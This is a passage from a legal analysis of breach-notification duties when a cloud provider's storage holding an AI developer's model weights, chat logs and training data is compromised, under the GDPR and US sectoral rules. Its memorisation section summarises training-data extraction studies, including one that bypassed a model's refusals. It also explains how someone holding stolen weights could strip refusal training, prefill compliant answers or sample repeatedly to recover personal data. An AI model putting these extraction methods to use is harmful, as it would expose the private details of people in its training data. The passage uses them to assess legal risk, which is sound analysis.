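None of this is law yet. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and Parliament should settle its own in February 2027 (Rudl 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Parliament's committees presented a first draft in July (Tar 2026, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*). The institutions can negotiate a common text only after Parliament has a position, so its timetable rules out the agreement by the end of 2026 that the heads of government had asked for.

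The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a June draft of the Council's position, shows both the Commission's wording and the governments' changes to it. The draft replaces the text of Article 33(1) and adds several paragraphs at the end of the article, but neither the Commission nor the governments change Article 33(2). Accounts of the October agreement mention no change to it either, though Parliament could still propose one.

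This would widen the gap between the two duties. A developer would no longer have to tell an authority about a breach of moderate risk, but its provider would still have to tell the developer. That is good for a developer worried about its weights. But authorities often learn that a provider was slow from the dates in its customer's report, so with fewer reports, they would probably miss more late notices.

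The Commission's proposal could also have weakened the provider's duty indirectly, by changing the definition of personal data. Information would not have been personal for a company that could not reasonably identify the person. This would have strengthened the argument of a provider whose customers hold their own keys that the encrypted files are not personal data in its hands. The Council rejected the new definition. According to KIberblick, it added an article under which data without direct identifiers may cease to be personal for some recipients, but companies that process data on another's behalf always remain under the GDPR. If that wording survives the negotiations, a cloud provider will find it very hard to argue that encrypted customer files are outside its responsibilities.

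### The worked example under the GDPR

We assume that the developer offers its chatbot in Europe, so the GDPR applies to both companies' handling of the chat logs. We also assume that the weights are not personal data, a question on which the EDPB issued an opinion in 2024.

The chat logs are personal data whatever the conversations say, because they contain names and e-mail addresses. The training text almost certainly contains personal data too, because the GDPR has no general exclusion for public information. If the GDPR covers the developer's training work, a web page about a named person's career is personal data, and so is a forum post signed with a recognizable username. Even the training code probably contains a little personal data, since programmers' names and e-mail addresses are usually recorded beside their changes. Three of the four items could therefore trigger Article 33(2),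 whereas only the chat logs were a strong candidate under the state laws.

It is harder to determine whether the provider is aware of a breach. The provider doesn't know whether the intruder copied anything, but this matters less under the GDPR than it would in California or Texas, because opening a file is enough to count as a breach. If the access logs show that someone used the credentials to open the chat logs, the provider is aware of a breach and must notify the developer.

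If the logs show only that the intruder could have opened the files, the provider could argue that it need not notify the developer. But it would have to explain to an authority why nine days of unauthorized control over the storage left it without reasonable certainty, and why its systems did not record which files the intruder opened. Notifying the developer would not require the provider to determine the risk or make a public statement. A cautious provider would send the notice, though one with thousands of customers in the same position might first spend some time looking for evidence that notice is not required.

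Suppose the provider detects the intrusion on day 9, investigates for three days and notifies the developer on day 12. The developer would then have until day 15 to report to an authority. Under the Omnibus, it would have until day 16 and would have to report only if it thought a high risk was likely. Private conversations linked to names could well meet that test. If the encryption keys were kept in a separate system that the intruder never reached, the developer would still know about the intrusion but might reasonably decide not to report it.

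The developer's report to the authority must describe the nature of the breach, the data and people concerned as far as possible, and the likely consequences. Article 28(3) requires the contract to oblige the provider to help with this, taking into account the information the provider has. The developer can therefore ask which storage the credentials opened and on which dates, and the answers would show that the intruder had been able to reach the model. But the duty to help concerns personal data. If the developer asked whether anyone had opened the weights file, the provider could decline to answer without breaching the GDPR, unless the answer also helped to explain what happened to the logs.

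These rules, like the state laws, do less for a developer that keeps its weights in an isolated account. If the intruder entered only that account, the only personal data exposed might be the username of the engineer who saved the file and a log of who had used it. The EDPB notes that such logs may be personal data about the person who carried out the operation. Because a processor does not assess risk, a single exposed username could in theory oblige the provider to notify the developer. In practice, the provider might say that it keeps such logs for its own security and is their controller, in which case it would not have to notify the developer.

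## Whether model weights and training artifacts are personal data

The worked example has so far assumed that weights are not personal data. If they are, the GDPR would require a provider to tell the developer about an intruder who accessed only the model.

Gold assumes that a theft of weights exposes no personal information. Most lawyers would probably agree, and he is probably right about American statutes that list identifiers. He also doubts that Article 33 of the GDPR covers a model that an attacker has corrupted, because nobody has "acquired" a "record". But under the GDPR, unauthorized access to personal data is enough for a breach, so whether a theft of weights counts depends on whether the weights contain information about identifiable people.

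### The EDPB and Hamburg disagree

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB whether a finished model always falls outside the definition of personal data, even if the developer trained it on personal data. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB answered that it does not always do so. According to paragraph 31, information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the model's parameters, and someone may be able to extract it even though the parameters look nothing like the original text. If they could do so by means they are reasonably likely to use, the model is not anonymous.

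Some models are easy to classify. If a developer adjusts a speech model on recordings of one person so that it imitates their voice, the weights inevitably contain information about that person. For models that nobody designed to provide personal data, paragraph 34 calls for a case-by-case assessment. The Board considers such a model anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person whose data went into the training:

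1. the likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods
2. the likelihood that someone would obtain the data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to

An authority has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people, given their cost, the time they take and the available technology. It should also consider "unintended third parties" who gain access to the model, and these would include a thief.

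The developer has to supply the evidence. It can show that it filtered its sources, or that it used differential privacy, a training method that adds measured noise to limit each record's influence on the result. It can also report how well the model withstood attacks, although the Board warns that such tests are evidence only about the attacks tried. The standard is strict because it applies to every person in the training data. A model trained on text about a hundred million people would fail the standard if an attacker could reliably recover one person's details.

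Five months earlier, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection had reached the opposite conclusion in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024). The commissioner argued that a language model contains no personal data, so storing one does not count as processing personal data. On this view, a cloud provider that held only a developer's weights would not be a processor for that file and would have no personal data breach to report.

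The commissioner's first reason is technical and rests on how models handle text as tokens, or fragments of words. Before training, software splits the name "Mia Müller" into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model's numbers then represent how likely one fragment is to follow another in a given context. The Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but each of these points to a particular person or to something that belongs to one, unlike a fragment such as "ller". The commissioner also rejects a comparison with encryption, because no key would restore the whole training text. Denmark's authority took a similar position in 2023, when it compared a model to a statistical report.

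This argument would also imply that ordinary documents and compressed files can't contain personal data, since a document's letters mean nothing individually and a compressed file contains no readable names. The EDPB points out that information can relate to a person even if its encoding hides the connection. And if an attacker can recover someone's address from a model, the loss of the rest of the training text doesn't protect that person.

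The commissioner's second reason is harder to dismiss. Under the Court's case law, a means of identifying someone does not count if it is illegal or takes disproportionate effort. Extracting training data usually takes a skilled, deliberate attack. The attacker also needs the original training text to tell real details from invented ones, and bypassing the developer's protections may be illegal in Germany.

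In the worked example, the same provider stores the weights and the training text, so the intruder may have copied both. If so, the intruder could read any personal data in the text directly. They would need to extract it from the model only if they had taken the weights without the text.

The argument about illegality is odd when the person with the model stole it. In July 2026 the EDPB adopted draft guidelines on anonymization that include cyber criminals among the people whose ability to identify someone matters, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation*. This is difficult to reconcile with the Court's statement that illegal means do not count. The draft may change, since the public could comment on it until 30 October (Inside Privacy, 2026).

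German regulators do not all share Hamburg's position. The federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), accepts that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word. National authorities are also supposed to take the utmost account of the EDPB's opinion. Developers and providers in Europe should therefore expect most regulators to start with the opinion's two likelihoods.

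### How much training text can be recovered

Researchers have measured memorization in several ways, and the results give each side something to use.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), trained hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. To measure the models' capacity, they used random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so anything a model retained must have been memorized. The models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that rate held for the much larger model in the worked example, its 500 billion parameters could store 1.8 trillion bits, or 225 gigabytes. If the developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, that would be about 0.12 bits per token, far too little to preserve most of the text. On average, Hamburg is right that training turns individual passages into general patterns.

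However, models memorize some texts much more than others. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, studied models whose weights anyone can download. They took 100-token passages from books, gave each model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 42 percent of the first Harry Potter novel well enough to produce the next 50 tokens more than half the time. For *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel, the figure was 0.13 percent. This is probably because popular books appear in the training data many times, in full and in quotations.

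Commercial services have guards against this, but they don't always work. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues asked four services to continue the opening of a book, then repeatedly asked for more (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They recovered 76.8 percent of the same Harry Potter novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 percent from Grok 3 without having to bypass any protections. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced up to 95.8 percent of a book after they bypassed its refusals. GPT-4.1 produced 4 percent before refusing to continue. Newer models have since replaced all four.

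A private person's details usually appear in training data far less often than the text of *Harry Potter*. A phone number that appears on one web page is closer to *Sandman Slim*, or rarer still, while a politician's biography may appear thousands of times. But models do sometimes memorize private details. The EDPB's opinion cites *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got ChatGPT to repeat a word endlessly until it began to produce training text instead. About 17 percent of the outputs they tested contained memorized personal details, such as e-mail addresses and phone numbers.

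*Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that memorization brings models under data protection law, although models may retain only a very small share of their training data. Under the EDPB's test, a small share can be enough. A large model trained on ordinary web text would probably fail that test unless its developer had made a considerable effort to prevent memorization. But the studies of books do not show how many private individuals a thief could identify from a current model, and an authority would need evidence about the particular model.

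### What changes when someone holds the weights

A chatbot includes software besides its model. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection explains that this software usually processes the user's question before the model receives it, and that filters check the answer before the user sees it. The filters are separate programs, so someone who copies the weights can run the model on another machine without them.

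The developer may also have trained the model itself to refuse requests for private details. The stolen weights retain this behavior, but the thief can remove it with a little further training, or get around it by writing the first words of a compliant answer and letting the model continue. The EDPB warns that measures aimed at a model's outputs may do nothing to stop someone with direct access from extracting personal data.

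A thief can also try as often as they like. If a model produces a certain detail with probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at one in a thousand, 3,000 attempts give a 95 percent chance of success. If each answer is 50 tokens, the attempts produce 150,000 tokens, which would cost less than 75 cents at the price RAND gave for running a stolen model. The operator of a public service could limit attempts, or notice the repeated questions and close the account.

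The thief would still have to recognize the true answer among thousands of false ones. The weights also help with this, because the thief can use them to calculate the probability of every possible continuation, which many public services do not reveal. If the model assigns a very high probability to each digit of a phone number, it has probably memorized the number. This is weaker evidence than a match in the training text, but it reduces the difficulty that Hamburg relies on.

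Even if a thief could extract personal data from a model, the law requires the means of identification to be "reasonably likely" to be used. VISCHER, a Swiss law firm, treats the prompt as the means of identification and would assess the likelihood of its use separately for each application. A competitor or foreign government that steals a model probably wants to run it or learn from it, and has easier ways to find personal data such as phone numbers. A criminal group might be more interested in extracting the data, particularly if the developer had trained the model on private messages or medical records.

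The same issue arises with a model the developer has not released. The EDPB accepts that an authority may reach a different conclusion about a model only employees can use than about a public one, because fewer people could attack the internal model. An unreleased model might therefore count as anonymous after relatively light testing, on the assumption that outsiders cannot access it. That assumption no longer holds if someone steals the provider's administrator credentials.

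### Data that are personal for one company and not for another

Even if the developer could identify people from its model, the provider might argue that the provider itself could not. This argument draws on the Court of Justice of the EU's judgment in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025) (EDPS v SRB). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, put Banco Popular Español through a rescue procedure in 2017. It then invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on a preliminary decision about compensation, and passed 1,104 of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte. Each comment carried a code in place of a name, and only the SRB could match the codes to the commenters. Some commenters complained that the SRB had never told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

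The Court decided that the comments were personal data for the SRB, which could identify the authors, but not necessarily for Deloitte. Deloitte could treat them as anonymous only if it could not undo the SRB's protective measures or identify the authors in some other way, such as by comparing the comments with other information. If Deloitte had passed the comments to someone who could identify the authors, they would have been personal data for that transfer.

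If the SRB failed to tell the commenters about Deloitte, it had still broken its duty to inform them, because the Court assessed that duty from the SRB's position when it collected the comments. The case concerned a regulation for EU institutions, but the Court interprets that regulation and the GDPR the same way. The Court sent the dispute back to a lower court, and the parties then withdrew it, according to Digital Watch's *SRB GDPR case withdrawn from EU court*. So no court decided whether Deloitte could have identified anyone.

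A provider whose customers keep their own keys could compare itself to Deloitte and cite the Court's remark that the law cannot give a company duties that require it to identify people when it is in no position to do so. But the provider can notify its customer without identifying anyone in the files, because it only needs to know which customer's storage the intruder entered. The customer can then work out who is affected.

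The draft anonymization guidelines would make it even harder for the provider to argue that the weights it stores are not personal data. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), data may be personal for one organization and anonymous for another, but the controller's perspective governs when a processor handles data on its behalf. If the weights are personal data for the developer, they would also be personal data in the provider's storage, whoever holds the encryption keys. The developer has the training text and unrestricted access to the model, so it is better placed than anyone to identify people from the weights.

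In practice, the provider in the worked example has never tested the model, so it can't tell by looking at the weights whether the model memorized thousands of addresses or nothing. It would have to rely on what the developer had told it, usually in the contract. Companies already find these rules hard to apply. An EDPB (2026) report on a stakeholder meeting about anonymization lists the articles on processors, security and breach notification among those that caused difficulties.

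### The dispute over the definition

The Digital Omnibus could have settled some of this in the providers' favor. In it, the Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data and adding an Article 41a, which would have let the Commission specify when data with the direct identifiers removed are no longer personal.

Supporters thought the new definition merely wrote the Court's approach into the law. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) backed both changes but objected that the Council's version would deliver less reform and give the EDPB more power. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed the definition in a joint opinion in February 2026. IAPP reported that they wanted it to say "what personal data is, instead of what it is not". They also did not think the Commission should decide which data fall outside the law.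 White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the change would significantly narrow the concept of personal data.

The critics had the stronger argument. Under EDPS v SRB, whose perspective matters depends on the circumstances, and the Court used the controller's perspective for the duty to inform people. A general rule that data are not personal for a company that cannot identify anyone would have omitted that part of the ruling.

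By April, most governments wanted to delete both proposals, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). In their place, the Council's presidency proposed an Article 29a, which would require the EDPB to issue an opinion on when removing identifiers prevents others from identifying people. The opinion would not directly bind companies or national authorities. In October, the Council agreed to keep the existing definition. Unless Parliament secures a different one, the EDPB will remain the main authority on whether weights are personal data, at least until the Court rules on a model.

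### California's wider definition

California's legislature addressed the question directly in Assembly Bill 1008 (AB 1008), which passed in 2024 and has been in force since January 2025. The bill amended the California Consumer Privacy Act, which is not the statute a developer would rely on to be told about a breach. Under the amended definition, personal information can exist in paper documents, ordinary digital files and "abstract digital formats", which include compressed or encrypted files and AI systems that are "capable of outputting personal information". This is close to the EDPB's approach, since both depend on what someone can get out of the model.

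The privacy act gives Californians rights over their information, such as the right to see it or have a company delete it. Its definitions apply only within the act, so the breach statute has its own list of covered information. Even in the act's provision letting people sue a company after certain data breaches, the legislature used a short list of identifiers from a separate security statute instead of the act's wider definition.

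One reason for this separation is that a person may reasonably want a company to delete a record of their shopping habits but would gain little from being notified each time an intruder might have seen it. The wide definition also excludes a lot of public information, including much of what people have published about themselves, so it would not necessarily cover everything a model trained on web data can reveal about them.

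A lawyer could still argue that the breach statute covers weights. If the training text included a leaked file of names and Social Security numbers, and the model had memorized some of them, a thief who copied the weights would arguably have acquired computerized data containing listed information, in an unusual format. AB 1008 offers some support, because it treats an AI system as a format in which personal information can exist. But the provider would have no reason to suspect that a weights file contained listed information, so the argument would have little chance unless someone had shown the model producing a real Californian's number.

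### Training text, feedback records and other artifacts

The position is clearer for most of the files that accompany the model. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for consultation, advises developers to reduce the personal data in training text by excluding some sites, filtering what they collect and keeping an inventory of it. Filters that search for patterns can remove phone numbers and e-mail addresses, but they would not catch a forum post about a named neighbor's drinking, so even a careful developer's training text will probably contain some personal data. The developer can also use the inventory to tell the cloud provider, before any breach, what kind of data the provider is storing.

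Developers often replace the names in chat logs with codes before training on them. Under EDPS v SRB, the logs remain personal data for a developer that keeps the table matching codes to users. The logs may still be personal data after the developer destroys the table, because people mention their own names, employers and towns in conversation.

Feedback records are the judgments that users and paid reviewers give on a model's answers, which developers use to improve it. The Court also held in EDPS v SRB that a personal opinion inherently relates to its author, so there is no need to examine its content, purpose or effects. A reviewer's comment that an answer was condescending is therefore personal data if the developer can identify the reviewer. If an intruder opened a file of such comments, that would be a personal data breach, and the provider would have to tell the developer. American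 state laws would not normally require notification for the same file. They might require it for a payment file with the reviewers' names and bank account numbers, if the file also contained the codes or passwords needed to access the accounts.

A checkpoint may be personal data even if the finished weights are not. A developer might train its model late in the process to withhold private details. Those details would be easier to extract from a checkpoint saved before that stage, so tests on the finished model would not show that the checkpoint was anonymous. Code and settings files contain little personal data beyond the names of the people who wrote them.

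### When weights are stored beside personal data

A notice about any of these files could alert the developer to a theft of its model. How much the developer could infer would depend on how it had arranged its storage.

If the chat logs and the weights are on the same virtual disk, and the intruder copies the whole disk from the provider's control plane, the provider cannot describe the breach truthfully without saying that someone copied the disk. The developer would then know that the intruder had copied the weights too. If the developer instead keeps both in a storage service that records access to each file separately, and the intruder opens both, the provider could list only the logs in its notice and still comply with Article 33. The developer would learn that someone had entered its storage, but not whether they had opened the weights.

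This gives developers a slightly absurd incentive to keep some personal data of their own beside the weights, because the GDPR would then make them more likely to hear about an intrusion. A short file with the names and work e-mail addresses of the engineers allowed to use the model might be enough. The developer would be the controller of that file, so the provider could not dismiss it as part of the provider's own security records. The GDPR requires a purpose for storing personal data, and controlling access to a valuable model is a legitimate one.

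The method works best where the intruder copied everything or, as in the worked example, where the provider cannot tell which files the intruder opened. Even then, the provider has to be reasonably certain that a breach took place. If the intruder opened the weights but left the list alone, the provider could say that there had been no breach of personal data.

### Why a developer may not want its weights to count

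A developer that wants its cloud provider to report a theft of weights alone has an interest in calling the weights personal data, but it has stronger reasons to say they are not.

If the weights contain personal data, people can ask the developer to correct or erase information about them in the model, which may be impossible without retraining it. Anyone who deploys the model may have to check whether the developer trained it lawfully. Under the EDPB's opinion, unlawful training can also affect whether later use of the model is lawful, whereas the GDPR would not apply to the operation of an anonymous model. These consequences affect the daily business of a company that sells access to its models, even if its weights are never stolen.

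If someone stole the weights, the developer might also have to report the loss to an authority and warn everyone whose details the thief could extract. It could not find them all, but Article 34 allows a public announcement instead where individual notices would take disproportionate effort. Few companies would want to announce that someone had stolen their most valuable model and that it might reveal private details.

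Developers are therefore likely to argue that their models are anonymous, and to collect evidence for it. A developer that considers its weights anonymous will leave them out of the description of stored personal data in its contract with the provider. If an intruder later copies only the weights, the provider can cite the contract and the developer's own tests as evidence that no personal data was taken. The developer would find it awkward to reply that its tests were wrong.

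The developer could argue that its model was anonymous while people used it only through the public service, and stopped being anonymous once a thief had direct access. EDPS v SRB gives this some support, because the Court accepted that impersonal data can become personal when a controller makes them available to someone with the means to identify people. But the Court was describing deliberate transfers. The EDPB also expects developers to consider direct access and unintended disclosure before they call a model anonymous. A developer that had properly assessed its model as anonymous would therefore already have concluded that a thief could not recover anyone's details.

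Declining to take a position on whether the model is anonymous does not help the developer either. If an authority cannot confirm from the developer's documents that the model is anonymous, it may find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. The developer would then have a better argument that its provider should have told it about the theft, but it would also face an investigation into its own training. The developer could avoid the choice with a contract that required the provider to report any intrusion into the developer's storage, whatever the files contained.

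## Health, finance and defense rules, and what triggers each

US federal notification rules for hospitals, investment firms, banks and defense contractors work a little like such a contract, and several extend to the companies that store data for these organizations. An AI developer benefits from the rules only if it belongs to one of these groups or, in some cases, works for a company that does.

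| Rule | What it protects | Event that counts | Who must notify the customer | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA (medical privacy) | Patient information that is not properly encrypted | Unauthorized acquisition, access, use or disclosure | The company storing the information | Without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovery |
| FTC Safeguards Rule (lenders and other non-bank finance companies) | Financial information about consumers | Acquisition of unencrypted information | Nobody; the finance company reports to the FTC | 30 days from discovery, for the report to the FTC |
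| Regulation S-P (brokers and investment firms) | Systems that hold information about investors | Access to the system | The service provider, under the firm's supervision | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| 2021 banking rule | Services that banks depend on | Disruption lasting, or likely to last, four hours or more | The service provider | As soon as possible |
| DFARS 252.204-7012 (defense contracts) | Restricted but unclassified technical information | Actual or possible compromise | No express duty; reports go to the Defense Department | 72 hours from discovery, for the report to the department |

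### Patient records and the models trained on them

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers most hospitals, doctors and health insurers, along with their business associates, the companies that handle patient information for them. A developer that trains a diagnostic model for a hospital on the hospital's records is normally a business associate, and so is the cloud provider that stores those records for the developer.

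HIPAA would apply to the chat logs in the worked example only if the developer ran the service for a hospital or insurer. A company that offers a chatbot to the public does not become a business associate merely because its users describe their illnesses. The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule covers companies outside HIPAA that keep health records for consumers. Like HIPAA, it requires service providers to tell the companies they serve about a breach. The rule might cover a chatbot that imports its users' medical records.

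*Notification by a business associate* (2009), section 164.410 of the federal government's online code of regulations (eCFR), sets out the current HIPAA duty. A business associate must give notice of a breach without unreasonable delay, and within 60 calendar days of discovering it. A breach counts as discovered on the first day that any of the associate's employees or agents knew of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence.

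This definition makes it harder for a provider to delay the deadline by not looking for breaches. In the worked example, the provider noticed the intruder on day 9, so the 60 days would end on day 69. If its monitoring had raised an alert on day 3 that nobody read, a regulator could count from day 3, making the deadline day 63. Either date is very late for a developer whose model may already be running on someone else's machines.

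HIPAA also deals with some of the uncertainty about copying by presuming that unauthorized access to patient information is a breach unless the company can show a low probability that the information was compromised. A provider without good logs would struggle to show this. But the presumption applies only once access has occurred, so the provider in the worked example could still dispute whether the intruder opened the records.

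Under guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces HIPAA, a cloud provider that stores encrypted records without the key is still a business associate, because it maintains the information even though it can't read it. The guidance settles for American health data a question that European cloud providers still contest under the GDPR. However, if the encryption meets the HHS standard, the provider doesn't have to report a breach to its customer unless the intruder also obtained the key.

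According to the same guidance, providers should plan for a malicious actor gaining access to their administrative tools, as happens in the worked example. A provider that ignored this risk could be violating HIPAA's security requirements even if it did not have to notify anyone.

A second, wider HIPAA duty covers security incidents. According to HHS's *If a CSP experiences a security incident* (a CSP is a cloud service provider), the contract must require the provider to report any security incident it becomes aware of. Security incidents include attempted and successful unauthorized access to information in a computer system, and the definition has no encryption exception. A developer could therefore learn of an intrusion into encrypted patient records even if it was not a reportable breach.

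HIPAA weakens this duty by leaving the detail, format and frequency of the reports to the contract. The parties could agree on a quarterly summary for incidents that seem minor. The guidance also concerns incidents involving patient information, so an intrusion into a separate account that held only weights would probably fall outside it.

Whether HIPAA protects the weights of a model trained on patient records can depend on whether those records identify patients. HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule Security Incident Procedures* (2022) describes electronic protected health information as information that identifies individuals and relates to their health, treatment or payment. HIPAA lets a company de-identify records by removing 18 kinds of identifier, or by having an expert determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. De-identified records are no longer protected, and if the developer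 trained only on them, the weights should not be protected either.

The answer is less certain for a model trained on full records. HIPAA protects information in any form or medium, so if the model can reproduce a named patient's diagnosis, its weights arguably contain protected information. The model may be fairly likely to memorize such details, because a hospital repeats a patient's name and conditions in dozens of notes. As under the state laws, a cloud provider would have no reason to suspect that the weights contain protected information. It also couldn't name the affected patients in its notice, although HIPAA requires this only "to the extent possible".

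A developer is unlikely to argue that its model weights are protected health information. A business associate may use and disclose such information only as its agreement with the hospital and HIPAA's privacy rules allow, so if the argument succeeded, the developer might be unable to offer the model to a second hospital. It would do better to store the weights beside the patient records, in an account that its HIPAA agreement with the cloud provider already covers, and have that agreement require the provider to report any intrusion into the account.

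### Lenders, brokers and investment firms

The FTC's Safeguards Rule applies to finance companies that other federal regulators do not supervise, such as mortgage lenders, tax preparers and car dealers that lease vehicles. It would cover an AI developer only if the developer was also in this kind of business, such as a lender that trains its own credit model.

The eCFR's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2002) protects "customer information", meaning nonpublic personal information about a finance company's own customers or the customers of other financial institutions that gave it the information. The company must tell the FTC within 30 days if someone acquires unencrypted information about at least 500 consumers. Encrypted information also counts as unencrypted if an unauthorized person accessed the encryption key.

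The rule doesn't require a cloud provider to tell the lender about the breach. The lender must choose capable providers, require them by contract to maintain safeguards and assess them periodically. A careful lender would also require them by contract to report intrusions, since it can't notify the FTC of a breach it doesn't know about. Another reason to require reports is that the rule treats a company as knowing whatever its employees, officers or "other agent" know. If a court regarded the cloud provider as an agent, the lender's 30 days could begin before the provider told it about the breach. Most cloud providers are probably independent contractors and not agents, but a lender might have to litigate the question.

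The Safeguards Rule treats unauthorized access as acquisition unless the company has reliable evidence that nobody acquired the information, or reasonably could have. The FTC's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2023), which explains the amendment that introduced the duty to report, gives the example of a lost laptop from an earlier rulemaking. The owner could rebut the presumption if it recovered the laptop and a forensic examination showed that nobody had opened the files. A company with poor logs would therefore have to report, though in California it might be able to say that it had no reason to believe anyone had copied anything.

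The FTC first proposed requiring reports only when misuse of the information had occurred or was reasonably likely. It dropped this test partly because companies could have avoided reporting by underestimating the likelihood of misuse. A provider would be making the same kind of estimate if it saw little danger to consumers because the thief was probably interested only in a model.

The weights of a credit model would rarely count as customer information. The rule excludes aggregate information that does not identify a consumer, and a model that relates income and debt to the chance of default contains mostly that kind of information. The weights of a lender's chatbot trained on customers' letters and account histories might count if the chatbot had memorized some of them.

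Regulation S-P is more promising for a developer. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applies this privacy rule to brokers, investment companies, registered investment advisers and transfer agents (which keep records of who owns securities). The SEC's 2024 amendments have applied to larger firms since 3 December 2025 and to smaller ones since 3 June 2026, according to Sidley's *U.S. SEC Regulation S-P* (2026).

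A firm must now have policies reasonably designed to ensure that its service providers notify it of certain breaches as soon as possible, and no later than 72 hours after becoming aware of them. Under the eCFR's *Procedures to safeguard customer information*, these are security breaches that result in unauthorized access to a "customer information system" maintained by the provider. *New SEC Cybersecurity Compliance Deadlines Are Coming*, a guide by the law firm Fisher Phillips, stresses that the 72-hour deadline depends on access to the system, whether or not sensitive information is affected.

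Suppose a broker trains a model to predict prices and keeps the model's weights in the same cloud storage system as its clients' account records. An intruder enters the system and copies only the weights. Under the GDPR, the cloud provider could say that nobody opened any personal data. Under Regulation S-P, the provider should still notify the broker, because the intruder entered a system that held customer information. If the provider learned of the intrusion on day 9, it should notify the broker by day 12.

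The companies might disagree about what counts as one system. The definition covers physical and virtual infrastructure and its components, if they are organized for handling customer information. A provider could argue that the weights were stored in a separate component that contains no customer information. That argument would be much weaker if the intruder had administrator credentials for the whole system, and stronger if the broker had put its weights in an isolated account.

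Enforcement is also a problem because the SEC's rule applies to the firm, not the cloud provider. Morrison Foerster's *U.S. SEC Adopts Amendments to Reg S-P* notes that the firm does not have to put these measures in a written contract. Without one, a small investment adviser could have a policy requiring its cloud provider to report within 72 hours but no practical way to enforce it.

If a firm can't tell whose information an intruder accessed, it must notify everyone whose sensitive information was in the affected system, except those it can reasonably rule out. It must do so within 30 days of learning of the likely access, unless it investigates and finds that substantial harm or inconvenience is unlikely. A broker could therefore have to notify all its clients because its cloud provider kept poor logs.

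Regulation S-P would not help most AI developers that sell to brokers. It defines a service provider as a company that receives customer information by providing services "directly" to a regulated firm. If a broker hires an AI developer and the developer rents storage from a cloud provider, the developer is the broker's service provider, but the cloud provider is not. The developer would be expected to warn the broker of a breach, but no one would be expected to warn the developer. HIPAA is better in this respect because its duties extend to each successive contractor that handles patient information.

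### A banking rule about disruption

In 2021, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve Board and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted a rule that applies directly to banks and their service providers, whether or not an incident involves personal information. A bank must notify its main federal regulator of a serious incident within 36 hours of determining that one has occurred. A service provider must notify each affected bank as soon as possible once it determines that an incident has materially disrupted or degraded its services for four hours or more, or is reasonably likely to.

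*Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (OCC, Federal Reserve Board and FDIC, 2021) explains why the agencies created a notification duty separate from contracts. In some of the 35 comments the agencies received, commenters argued that contracts already covered incident notices and should continue to do so. The agencies agreed that contracts generally covered the subject, but thought it important enough for an independent duty that would be consistent and enforceable without rewriting contracts. An AI developer could argue on the same grounds for an independent duty to give notice of stolen weights.

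The duty applies to services covered by the Bank Service Company Act, which lets banking regulators oversee outside companies that do work such as bookkeeping and data processing for banks. Cloud services that support a bank's accounts would probably qualify, but storage for an experimental model might not. The OCC's version of the rule was still in the code in June 2026, and the eCFR's *Authority, purpose, and scope* confirms that it applies to service providers as well as banks.

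Stealing a model would meet only one of the two conditions for notification. The agencies define a computer-security incident as an occurrence that causes actual harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information. Copying a bank's secret fraud-detection model harms its confidentiality, so the theft is an incident. But the provider must notify the bank only if the incident also disrupts a service, and the original model still works normally after it is copied.

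An intruder who slowed the bank's systems by copying the weights at full speed could still finish well within four hours, so even careless copying might not trigger the rule. The provider's response is more likely to do so. If the provider had to shut down the storage for an afternoon to replace stolen credentials, the bank would have a strong claim to be notified, although the notice could cover only the outage.

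The agencies rejected some commenters' request to extend the provider duty to companies with access to bank customers' information, whether or not the Bank Service Company Act covered them. They also narrowed their original proposal, which would have required a provider to report an incident that it believed in good faith "could" disrupt services. Under the final wording, the provider must first determine that disruption has happened or is reasonably likely. This spares banks many unnecessary warnings, but it also lets the provider decide when the duty begins, as in California.

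### Defense contracts and restricted technical information

The Defense Department's rule comes closest to protecting the weights themselves. It is a contract clause, 252.204-7012 in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the department's purchasing rules. The May 2024 version protects "covered defense information", which includes unclassified technical information that has a military or space application and is subject to restrictions on who may see or use it. Such information is covered only if the department supplied it for a contract, or if the contractor developed, received, used or stored it in carrying out the contract.

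Under the clause, technical information can be technical data or computer software, such as data sets, source code and executable code. A file of weights could count as data or as part of a program, so its format is unlikely to be the main difficulty in applying the clause.

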